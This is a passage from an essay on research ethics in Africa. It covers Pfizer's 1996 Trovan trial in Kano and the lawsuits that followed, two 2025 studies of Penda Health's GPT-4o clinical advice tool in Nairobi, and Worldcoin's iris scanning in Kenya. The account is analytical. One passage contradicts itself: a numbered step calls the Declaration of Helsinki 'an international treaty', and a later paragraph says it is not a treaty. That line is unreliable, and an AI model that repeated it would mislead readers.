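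| Earlier testing | Nobody had tried this form of Trovan on humans, and animal studies pointed to serious side effects | More than 5,000 patients had taken the drug, by mouth or by drip, and two dosing studies had included children |
| Ceftriaxone dose | Children got a third of the recommended dose, to make Trovan look better | The injections were painful, and the smaller dose was still about 620 times the level that kills the bacteria |
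| Aftercare | The team left after two weeks and arranged none | Children who needed more care went to a local hospital, and the team returned to examine participants in May |
| Deaths and injuries | Trovan or weak doses of ceftriaxone caused them | Meningitis caused them |

Pfizer also argued that its presence had helped. Meningitis kills about four in ten people who go untreated, according to its statement in Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer Responds to Washington Post Article on Trovan Trials in Nigeria*. Up to 20% of patients died in the first weeks of the epidemic, and 10.7% died overall. An oral antibiotic would spare children painful injections and the danger of dirty needles. Epidemics of this kind do not occur in the US or Europe, so Pfizer could not have tested the drug during one at home. The company also donated medicines and equipment worth 18 million naira to Kano State.

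Later evidence favours Pfizer on the ceftriaxone dose. In a 2003 study sponsored by Doctors Without Borders, a single injection of 100 milligrams per kilogram worked well against epidemic meningitis, and 5% to 6% of patients died. The children in Kano received more than twice that amount in total over five days. The study was done seven years after the trial, so it can't show what Pfizer's doctors knew in 1996, but it makes it unlikely that the lower doses caused many deaths.

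Pfizer's claim to have saved lives is weaker. Pfizer put survival at 94.4% with Trovan and 93.8% with ceftriaxone, against just under 90% for patients outside the trial. But it also quoted, without vouching for it, evidence to a Nigerian inquiry that the hospital had 6,133 cases and 247 deaths, a survival rate of about 96%. If those figures are right, patients in the trial did no better than the hospital's patients as a whole. Neither comparison is reliable, though, because the children in the trial were not chosen at random.

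### The approvals and the ethics letter

On 15 March 1996, Pfizer asked Nigeria's drug regulator to support the export of Trovan, and enclosed a sample letter for it to send to the FDA. The regulator sent its letter five days later, and the FDA cleared the shipment the same day.

The regulator's letter plainly covered investigational use, but the other approvals are less clear. The federal health ministry's letter described emergency supplies that Pfizer had donated, and Kano State's letter allowed the company's staff to "participate in treating patients". Pfizer says its representatives had explained the study to officials in person. Even so, someone who read only those two letters might have thought Pfizer was bringing aid.

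Pfizer had also shown US regulators a letter, dated 28 March 1996, in which a Kano hospital's ethics committee appeared to approve the trial. In January 2001 the Washington Post reported that the hospital had no ethics committee at that time, and that Dutse's office had written the letter later and backdated it. Pfizer itself said in its 2007 court defence that neither the Infectious Disease Hospital nor the nearby teaching hospital had a formal committee. It argued that Nigerian law did not require ethics committee approval.

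That may be correct under Nigerian law. But Pfizer could not have tested an unapproved drug on children in a US hospital without committee review. By its own account, it did in Nigeria what its home country would have prohibited, which comes close to the strict definition of ethics dumping. That definition also requires that the research harmed or exploited the children, which depends largely on whether their parents knew about it.

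Idris Mohammed, a Nigerian expert who led a task force on the epidemic, ordered a halt to the trial. Pfizer claims that he had earlier approved the protocol and turned against the study when the company refused to give him equipment for his private hospital. The state government let the work continue, and the federal health ministry later condemned his intervention.

### Consent in an emergency

Parents with a dying child are frightened and have little time. They can still make a decision, but they need to know that the doctors are testing a drug, that chance will decide which drug the child gets, and that proven treatment is available elsewhere. The last point was especially important in Kano because the clinic offering that treatment was on the same hospital grounds. Parents who entered the trial made a real choice if the nurses told them about the clinic. Otherwise, many probably thought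 the trial was ordinary treatment, so they agreed to have their child treated but did not consent to research.

Oral consent was not wrong in itself, since written forms are of little use to parents who cannot read, but it made it hard to prove afterwards what the parents had heard. In its defence, Pfizer cited the nurses' explanations and a video of the study, but no signed or witnessed forms. If someone independent of the company had witnessed each conversation and signed a record, there would have been much less to dispute. *Pfizer should make ethics a priority*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, supports the parents' version, but no court ever heard the nurses and parents and decided which account was true.

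Doctors Without Borders (MSF) thought the trial was wrong whatever the parents had agreed to. In MSF's *Pfizer promoted misleading and false accusations*, Jean-Hervé Bradol, a former president of its French section, said "it was not a time for a drug trial". The hospital was full of critically ill patients, and he thought doctors should have used treatments they knew worked. Pfizer replied that MSF's drug, an oily form of chloramphenicol, required a painful injection and was not approved in Nigeria or the US.

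Bradol's rule would have a serious drawback if researchers applied it everywhere. Doctors can learn how a drug performs in an epidemic only by trying it in one, and a better drug might save many people in the next. But epidemics in this part of Africa come in the dry season, between November and June, so a sponsor can write its protocol, help a hospital set up an independent committee and train nurses to explain the study before the next outbreak. Pfizer planned its trial in a few weeks, after the epidemic had begun.

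US rules allow research without consent in some emergencies. Later in 1996, the FDA adopted an exception for patients in life-threatening danger, but it applies only if there is no practical way to get consent and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Neither condition held in Kano, where the parents were at the hospital and doctors already had drugs that worked.

### The search for a court

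The Washington Post described the trial in December 2000, and families sued in Nigeria's Federal High Court the following year but did not get a judgment on whether Pfizer had wronged them. A government committee of inquiry called the trial illegal in a March 2001 report, which the government did not publish. Pfizer had some fair complaints about the inquiry. The chairman had opposed the trial in 1996 and gave evidence to his own committee, and the health ministry was a defendant in the families' case.

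Kano State brought civil and criminal cases against Pfizer in 2007, and the federal government also sued. Pfizer argued that Kano's three-year time limit for suing had long expired, and that a state could not claim damages for injuries to individuals.

Other families had sued in the US in 2001 and 2002 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". The statute does not list those wrongs. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could recognise a few modern ones if the rule against them was as definite and widely accepted as the bans on piracy and attacks against ambassadors had been in the eighteenth century.

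A trial judge dismissed the families' claims in 2005. In January 2009 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, revived them by two votes to one in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer*. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. International law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. The judges relied on the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, and on the Declaration of Helsinki, an international treaty on civil rights and the laws of individual countries.
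2. The ban is universal, specific and of concern to countries jointly, so it meets the *Sosa* test.
3. A private company can be liable if it acted together with a government. The families alleged that Nigeria had requested the drug, provided two wards and assigned doctors and nurses to the study.

Pfizer's best defence in Nigeria was that officials had been involved in the trial. At the third step, this worked against the company, because the more closely officials had been involved, the easier it was to argue that Pfizer and the state had acted together.

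Judge Richard Wesley dissented. He called nonconsensual experiments by private actors "deplorable", but thought international law prohibited only states from conducting them. He also thought his colleagues had chosen freely from a "seemingly limitless menu of sources" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Does Involuntary Medical Testing by a Corporation Violate International Law?*, 2009). His worry about their sources is reasonable, because the Declaration of Helsinki is not a treaty between states.

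The court had assumed that the families' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage. Pfizer (2009) stressed that the ruling was procedural and did not decide the merits. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in June 2010. WLF's *Pfizer, Inc. v. Abdullahi*, from a US legal group that supported the company, called the Supreme Court's refusal a setback and described the drug trial as emergency aid to sick children. Pfizer and the families reached a confidential settlement in February 2011, so the case never went to trial.

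### Who received the money

Pfizer settled with Kano State in July 2009, six months after the Second Circuit's ruling. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the American case put pressure on the company. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $75 million. The state was to receive $10 million for legal costs and $30 million for health projects of its choice. Participants could claim from a fund that would pay up to $35 million, depending on the number of valid claims.

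A board of six, half chosen by Pfizer and half by the state, decided who was eligible for compensation and how much each person received. More than 500 people filed claims, although the trial had enrolled only about 200 children, so the board asked for DNA samples to identify the real participants. Anyone who accepted money had to give up all other claims against Pfizer, including those in the US.

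In August 2011 the fund made its first payments, to four families whose children had died. Each received $175,000, which equals $35 million divided by 200. In November 2013, victims sued again, alleging that Pfizer had broken the settlement by narrowing the criteria. A year later, 14 victims who had passed the DNA tests received a full and final payment, according to CRIN, a children's rights organisation.

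The board needed a way to reject false claims, but the delay made it much harder for real participants to prove theirs, because they had to show in 2010 that they had been in a particular ward in 1996. Pfizer says it gave each child an identity card and left records with the hospital, but these evidently did not settle who had taken part. Signed consent forms would have helped here too, by showing which families had joined the study.

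The delay also made the money less useful. A child disabled by meningitis or by a drug needs care and schooling most in the first years, but the first payments came fifteen years later. By then, doctors probably could not establish what had caused a particular injury. Because the cases ended in settlements, the families never got a ruling on whether Pfizer had deceived them. A sponsor could avoid much of this by setting up a compensation fund before a study starts, with a list of participants and an independent body to assess injuries.

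### How the American route closed

In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute does not ordinarily cover wrongs committed abroad. A claim could go ahead only if it had a strong enough connection with the US. The Kano families would have had to rely on the planning in Connecticut, because the doctors had treated the children in Nigeria.

*Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) then barred these claims against foreign companies. The ruling would not have protected Pfizer, which is American, but a British or Chinese company that ran the same trial could not have been sued this way.

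In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), people who said they had been child slaves on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire argued that the companies had made the important decisions in the US. The court held that general corporate activity there was not enough. Under that ruling the Kano families would have had a difficult case, but they might still have had an argument, since Pfizer's staff in Connecticut had planned one particular study and sent doctors to run it.

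In the last case, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, alleged that the technology company Cisco had designed a surveillance system that Chinese authorities used to find and torture them. Much of the alleged design work took place in California, so the suit had a stronger link to the US than many earlier ones. On 23 June 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that courts may not create any new claims under the statute. At most, it still covers piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, the official promise of safe passage. The majority reasoned that such suits interfere with foreign policy and that only Congress should decide who can sue.

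Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the court was overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She cited a count of only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 had succeeded, to show that such suits had not overwhelmed the courts. Under the new rule, a claim like *Abdullahi* would fail even if every allegation were true and Pfizer had planned the whole trial in the US.

*Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) predicts that future human rights cases will rely on other US statutes or on foreign law. The statutes it names cover torture, extrajudicial killing and human trafficking, so they would rarely apply to a drug trial or a test of an AI product. Victims can still bring an ordinary injury claim under their own country's law in a US court, but the judge may dismiss it if that country's courts are better placed to hear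 it. The trial judge in *Abdullahi* had been ready to leave the families' case to Nigerian courts for this reason. People harmed by a foreign developer may therefore have to start in the host country's courts, as workers in Kenya have done against Meta.

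## AI advice for clinicians in Nairobi, tested in two studies

In Nairobi, the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health built an AI tool for its own patients, and foreign funders paid to test whether it worked. Pfizer, by contrast, had brought its own drug and doctors to Kano. Penda has 16 clinics and about 400,000 patient visits a year. Its tool, AI Consult, reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. Two large studies tested it in 2025. One asked every patient for written consent, while the other relied on the clinics' general consent form.

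Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed for NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

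### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced a first version in February 2024. A clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked a button, and the system sent the notes, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in 56,050 visits over the next eight months. By the end of that period, they were using it in almost half of all visits.

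Penda's quality team audited 100 of these cases and found no harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which a panel of doctors read 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The panel judged that 115 of the tool's answers, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful recommendations, and that 37 of these raised major safety concerns. If Penda's team had applied the same standard to similar cases, it would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases, so it was probably more lenient.

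Some of the tool's errors came from a lack of local context. It misread "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Part of this gap may come from how the reviewers counted adoption. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the major cases, they found that in most of them the tool had missed something or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. Changing nothing counts as following that kind of advice, whereas following helpful advice takes work. The reviewers found no patient who had come to harm from the tool's bad advice.

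Penda advertised for the reviewing doctors on 30 January 2025, the same day it began rolling out a second version, so it had only its own audit and testing to rely on when it decided to go ahead.

The second version runs automatically, without a button. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks it in the background and usually answers within three seconds. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still reject the advice and makes the final decision.

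### The study OpenAI paid for

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for a study of the results and helped analyse them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The larger number probably comes from two swapped digits, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits for one group, while the paper lists 20,589.

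OpenAI selected a panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

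*Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warned that these very high error rates may have inflated the reported benefit. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than by chance. They also judged only the notes and never saw the patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues' notes. Part of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping.

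Patients reported no clear difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Fewer than four in ten gave an answer, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to good prescribing. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

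The software had little effect in its introductory month, when clinicians often ignored red alerts. Penda responded by coaching them individually and telling each one how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The reported benefit is therefore the combined effect of the tool and considerable encouragement from managers.

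### Alerts that the comparison group never saw

AI Consult also checked the notes of clinicians in the comparison group but hid the results from them. This let the researchers compare how often each group triggered and resolved alerts. In three cases that staff reported as safety incidents, a hidden red alert might have prevented the mistake if the clinician had seen and acted on it. The patient in one of these cases, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The software had produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs.

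An infant in the tool group also died, after the tool issued red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not yet work reliably.

Penda could defend hiding the alerts as Varmus and Satcher defended the placebo groups in the zidovudine trials. The young adult received the care that Penda's clinicians ordinarily gave, and nobody knew yet whether the alerts would help. Nearly half of the comparison group's visits triggered a red alert at the first check, so a red alert was not a rare emergency signal. Showing clinicians all the alerts would have ended the comparison.

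But a warning about this patient already existed and could have been shown. Penda could have chosen a few dangers in advance, such as very low oxygen or chest pain with a racing heart, and shown those alerts to all clinicians. This would probably have affected too few visits to spoil the comparison.

### The randomised trial

The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first rollout ended. PATH, a health nonprofit in Seattle, sponsored it, and the Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

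In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

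Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, this means the tool reduced them by an estimated 23% or so, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

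The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was likely to miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to give a clear answer.

The timing may also have hidden some of the benefit. In the first study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes without needing an alert. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of those clinicians moved to the comparison group and took their better habits with them.

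As in the first study, the notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. Both studies found that clinicians recorded better decisions with the tool, but neither showed that it made patients healthier.

The reviewing doctors also read 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and rated 42 of them as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Six patients in the trial died, and an independent review linked none of the deaths to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance "was safe", but they acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm, so it is more accurate to say that they found no sign of such harm.

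### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Slightly more treatments failed with the tool in the raw count, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool. The most likely reason is that the two groups of patients attended a different mix of clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, and the two groups of clinicians ended up unevenly spread across the network. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

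If treatment failed more often at the clinics where most patients were in the tool group, the tool's overall figure would look bad even if it helped everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is common | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic where failure is rare | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 48 of 3,000 (1.6%) |
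| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic. Its overall failure rate is still higher, because three-quarters of its patients went to the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within the same clinic largely removes the problem, so the adjusted ratio of 0.77 is a better guide than the raw percentages.

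The estimate could still be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues report that the result favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent. NPR described the result as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", while noting that it was not statistically significant. Listeners would not have known from this description that the tool group had eight more failures.

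### What the patients agreed to

The first study asked patients only about the use of their data, not about the use of an unproven tool during their visit.

| | OpenAI-funded study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers called it | Quality improvement | Clinical trial |
| Patients' consent | Penda's general form, which covered research on data without identifiers and follow-up calls | Written consent before the visit, with an explanation that clinicians would use an AI tool |
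| Refusals | 11,664 of 52,409 eligible visits had no agreement to the form (22%) | 322 of 10,913 eligible people declined (3%) |
| Clinicians' consent | Written consent for a survey | Written consent to take part |

The general form is a type of broad consent, which under the Common Rule would not cover trying a new tool on someone. Korom and colleagues left out the records of patients who had not agreed to the form. They do not report that Penda left these patients out of the rollout, and the design suggests it didn't, because Penda switched the tool on for particular clinicians, not particular patients. Someone who refused to take part in research could still have had a visit in which GPT-4o advised the clinician.

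In the comparison group, the hidden checks sent patients' notes to OpenAI's model although no clinician would see the answer, so the patients could not benefit. The notes had no names on them, which limits the harm to privacy. But unless Penda turned these checks off for people who had refused the form, it used their notes only for research, to measure the tool.

Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended, and none did. This is weak evidence that they were content, because the general consent form was not specific to this study, so patients may not have known they were in it.

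The trial did better because research assistants told people about the AI tool before the visit, but it may not have given them much more control. The tool ran for every clinician in the group assigned to it, and the published account does not mention switching it off for patients who declined. Those patients may have been left out of the data and the follow-up calls but still seen by a clinician using the tool. To give them a real choice, Penda would have had to offer a clinician without the tool or turn it off for that visit.

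The two refusal rates are not directly comparable because the trial excluded people who did not want follow-up calls before refusals were counted, which made its rate look lower. Still, the trial shows that asking patients for consent was possible. Its staff obtained written consent from 10,591 patients in about twelve weeks, nearly twice the number of visits that doctors rated for the main result of the first study.

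Asking for consent also had a drawback, in that the trial left out people who needed emergency care and those who could not consent because of impaired mental capacity. Some of them might have gained most from an extra check, but the trial did not test how the tool works for them.

Clinicians were also subjects of both studies, since the researchers changed how they worked and measured what they did. In the first study, Penda assigned them to groups, tracked how they responded to alerts and ranked them, but sought their written consent only for the survey. An employer can normally introduce new software and check whether staff use it, but it is different when an outside company pays for an experiment on the staff and publishes the results. In the trial, researchers asked clinicians for written consent and excluded 570 patients whose visits involved a clinical officer who had not consented.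 This suggests that clinicians could refuse, although employees may find it hard to refuse a study their employer supports.

### The ethics committee's reasons

The ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a health charity based in Nairobi, approved both studies. It required no further consent for the first because patients would have received the same care in the rollout without the study, Penda already collected all the data in its routine work, and the researchers would analyse the data without identifiers.

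The data were collected routinely and had identifiers removed, which is good reason not to ask patients again about using them. But this is irrelevant to whether patients should have known about the tool. The case for not telling them depends entirely on the claim that the study did not change anyone's care.

Penda had some grounds for the claim. It had used AI advice for a year, it wanted to improve its service, and starting with half the clinicians is a sensible precaution with new software. If the rollout would have happened the same way without OpenAI, the research consisted only of reading the records afterwards.

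Penda and OpenAI seem to have planned the study and the rollout together. The committee's approval number dates from 2024, before the rollout started. Penda assigned clinicians at random, and the software ran hidden checks on the comparison group, which makes sense mainly as a way to measure the tool. An abstract with the same title as the study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), describes the clinicians as "block-randomized" and states a hypothesis. The main text of Korom and colleagues' paper doesn't make clear whether the comparison group could still use the first version of the tool. If Penda had switched it off, that group's patients lost any benefit they would otherwise have had from it.

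The study was almost certainly research by the Common Rule's definition, because its stated aims included giving other health systems a framework for adopting such tools. Despite the label "quality improvement", Penda and OpenAI took it to an ethics committee and several government bodies for review. The label did affect consent. The same committee approved written consent for a trial of nearly the same tool in the same clinics a few weeks later.

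It is unclear whether a US committee would have made the same decision. The Common Rule allows a committee to waive consent if a study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. The trial makes it hard to argue that consent was impracticable. The level of risk is debatable. A clinician checked all the advice, and ordinary care also contained many errors, but Mateen called this "potentially very risky technology" in GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*.

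A similar study in Nigeria suggests that the Nairobi study might have required parental consent for children if the researchers had called it research from the start. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested AI advice at two Nigerian clinics where doctors on site also assessed the patients. Yale University sponsored the study, and its listing on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Can Feedback From a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, includes parental consent as a requirement for children.

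But American practice is often looser. NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, has randomised patients and clinicians to different reminders and alerts as quality improvement, without asking patients for consent. A private US clinic chain with money from OpenAI could probably have done what Penda did, and the Common Rule would not have applied.

A European committee would more likely have asked for individual consent. EU law treats most software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient as a medical device. Studies of unapproved devices generally need each participant's consent, except in some emergencies. Hospitals that build a device for their own patients have lighter duties, so a committee might not have required consent. Kenya's medical device regulator decided before the trial that AI Consult was outside its responsibilities.

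### Was this ethics dumping?

The case against calling it that is strong. OpenAI credits the idea to Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, and Penda developed the tool with its clinicians and an Indian software company. The ethics committee, the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and the national science commission all approved the first study. Kenyan researchers helped lead the trial. The need is also local, since clinical officers work with little support and the studies tested whether the tool helped their own patients. The Surfaxin trial in Latin America, by contrast, would have tested a drug mainly for sale in rich countries.

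Approval by many bodies proves less than it seems to. Tanzanian committee staff told Haule and colleagues that they could not assess whether an algorithm was fair. There is no evidence that the Kenyan committee had the same difficulty, but its published reasons cover data and continuity of care, not the risk of bad advice.

Korom and a colleague, who co-wrote both studies, hold stock options in Penda. Local control makes it harder to describe the project as imposed by a foreign sponsor, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, because a Kenyan company can have its own reasons to want a good result and to keep consent simple.

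The first study probably falls outside the strict definition of ethics dumping, because there is little evidence that the US would have refused it or that it harmed or exploited anyone. The hidden alerts come closest to harm, but an American hospital testing the same software could have hidden them too. The study's real fault was that Penda's patients did not get a proper chance to agree to the tool itself, which patients in the US often don't get either.

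### Who is responsible for bad advice

Because clinicians make the final decision, they are likely to take the blame. Penda's system records whether a red alert was still unresolved when the visit ended. If a patient comes to harm after a clinician has ignored an alert, the record will look bad for the clinician, even if many earlier alerts were unhelpful. In the trial, the reviewers thought clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice were unjustified in 716 of 1,000 cases.

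If the advice is wrong and the clinician follows it, responsibility is harder to assign. OpenAI supplied a general model, Penda wrote the instructions that set the thresholds for alerts, and the software company built the system around them. Because the device regulator is not involved, an injured patient would probably have to sue the clinic or the clinician, and the clinician could say they had relied on a tool their employer urged them to use. Penda should therefore accept responsibility for the tool's advice in writing before asking its staff to rely on it.

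### Who gained

Penda's patients apparently still had access to the tool after the studies. NPR reported in July 2026 that Njeri had used it a few months earlier with a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show that the tool improves health overall, but this one shows it was still in use after the trial. The women in India's unscreened groups and the children in Kano had no comparable benefit during their trials.

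The model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, not including the cost of building the system, training staff or checking for errors. At that rate, OpenAI's fees for all of Penda's visits would be around $16,000 a year. Patients in the tool group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, according to the adjusted estimate. Penda can replace GPT-4o with another company's model, which gives it some protection if OpenAI raises its prices.

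Other clinics can use part of the work because the researchers published the full instructions for the model. Outside groups can also arrange a test version of the whole system for $700 plus up to $500 a month, but must negotiate with Penda and its software partner for commercial use.

OpenAI gained evidence from tens of thousands of real visits, which it could not easily have obtained elsewhere. It announced the first study under the line "Study of 40,000 patient visits finds clinicians using AI copilot made fewer errors", and reported much further down that patients' outcomes showed no significant difference. By October 2026 the company was offering a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified professionals in the US, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). The Kenyan results are useful publicity for that product, although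 they concern a different tool.

Like OpenAI, the University of Birmingham led with the good news, using the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although the trial had found no significant effect on its main outcome.

Under the fair benefits approach, Penda's patients and staff did reasonably well. They got training, a cheap tool they could keep, and an answer to a question that mattered to them. It is harder to tell whether their share was fair, because nobody has published an estimate of what the evidence was worth to OpenAI. The patients whose notes produced that evidence did not take part in negotiating the exchange.

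In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme of funding, technology and technical support. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 per clinic. At the trial's prices, using the model for the roughly 25,000 visits an average Penda clinic has each year would cost about $1,000, so most of the cost of such a programme is likely to be equipment, training and support. Clinics that come to depend on this help will need other funding when it ends.

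The announcement came five months before the trial's results appeared, when the published evidence showed better notes but no clear gain for patients. Starting before the evidence was complete was reasonable, because the tools are cheap, doctors are scarce and newer models are much better than GPT-4o. But the organisers could also use the programme to settle the question that the trial left open. Mateen's 139,000 patients would be only 139 per clinic across 1,000 clinics, though a study that randomised whole clinics would need more patients. The organisers could choose at random which clinics get the tools first, tell patients about the tools, and let anyone who objects see a clinician without AI advice.

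## Iris scans for cryptocurrency in Kenya

In mid-2023, Kenyans queued in Nairobi to have their eyes scanned for money, whereas Penda's patients had come for medical care and encountered the AI tool as part of the visit. Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and the entrepreneur Alex Blania founded in 2019, offered each person digital tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50) for images of their face and irises. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the companies behind the project had collected this data unlawfully, partly because they had paid for it. That part of the ruling could also affect researchers, who often pay volunteers.

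### What the Orb collects and why

The project, now called World, scans people with a sphere called the Orb. In April 2022 Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi of BuzzFeed News reported that the Orb measured body temperature, mapped the face in three dimensions, and took video and pictures of the body, face, eyes and irises. Most of this was meant to check that the Orb was scanning a living person and not a photograph, while the iris images were meant to tell one person from another.

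Software turns the iris image into a string of characters called an iris code. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a paper from the Worldcoin Foundation and the company Inversed Tech, explains that the system compares each new code with those already stored and accepts the person only if it finds no match. The software must be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a newcomer to a database of a million people would have about a 63% chance of being rejected as a duplicate. The paper also warns that a leak from a central database of iris codes could be serious, and proposes a way to spread the codes over several computers.

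Worldcoin said it needed the scans to stop people from claiming tokens twice. Its founders hoped to give digital money to everyone on Earth and eventually provide a universal basic income. But proof that an online user is a unique human is valuable beyond the token scheme, because bots can now pass for people. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World began offering this proof to Zoom's business customers in October 2026 to protect them against faked video callers. Investment firms were among the first to try it.

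### The field tests

By December 2021, before the currency existed, Worldcoin had signed up 230,000 people in 17 countries with 30 of its iris-scanning Orbs. Four months later it was storing almost half a million iris scans to train its algorithms. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi of MIT Technology Review, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*, found Worldcoin recruiters in two dozen countries, mostly developing ones.

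The company openly described the work as product testing in its contract for Orb operators, who recruited and scanned people. Blania told BuzzFeed News that the tests showed how the Orb performed in different climates. In Kenya's heat, for example, engineers saw reflections that they had never seen in their German office. The consent form for the people scanned listed the uses of their data, including training a neural network to recognise irises.

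The scans may have contributed less to the final software than these documents suggest. According to Worldcoin's *Iris Semantic Segmentation Model Card*, the company trained the iris software it later published on 7,933 images of 541 people from a University of Notre Dame dataset, and used no data from its own users. Worldcoin's *IRIS Performance Card* adds that its in-house test images came mainly from paid participants recruited by a partner organisation. The company may have used the field scans for earlier versions or for other parts of the system. But if a few hundred research subjects and some paid participants were enough for the published software, it is harder to justify keeping half a million people's iris scans.

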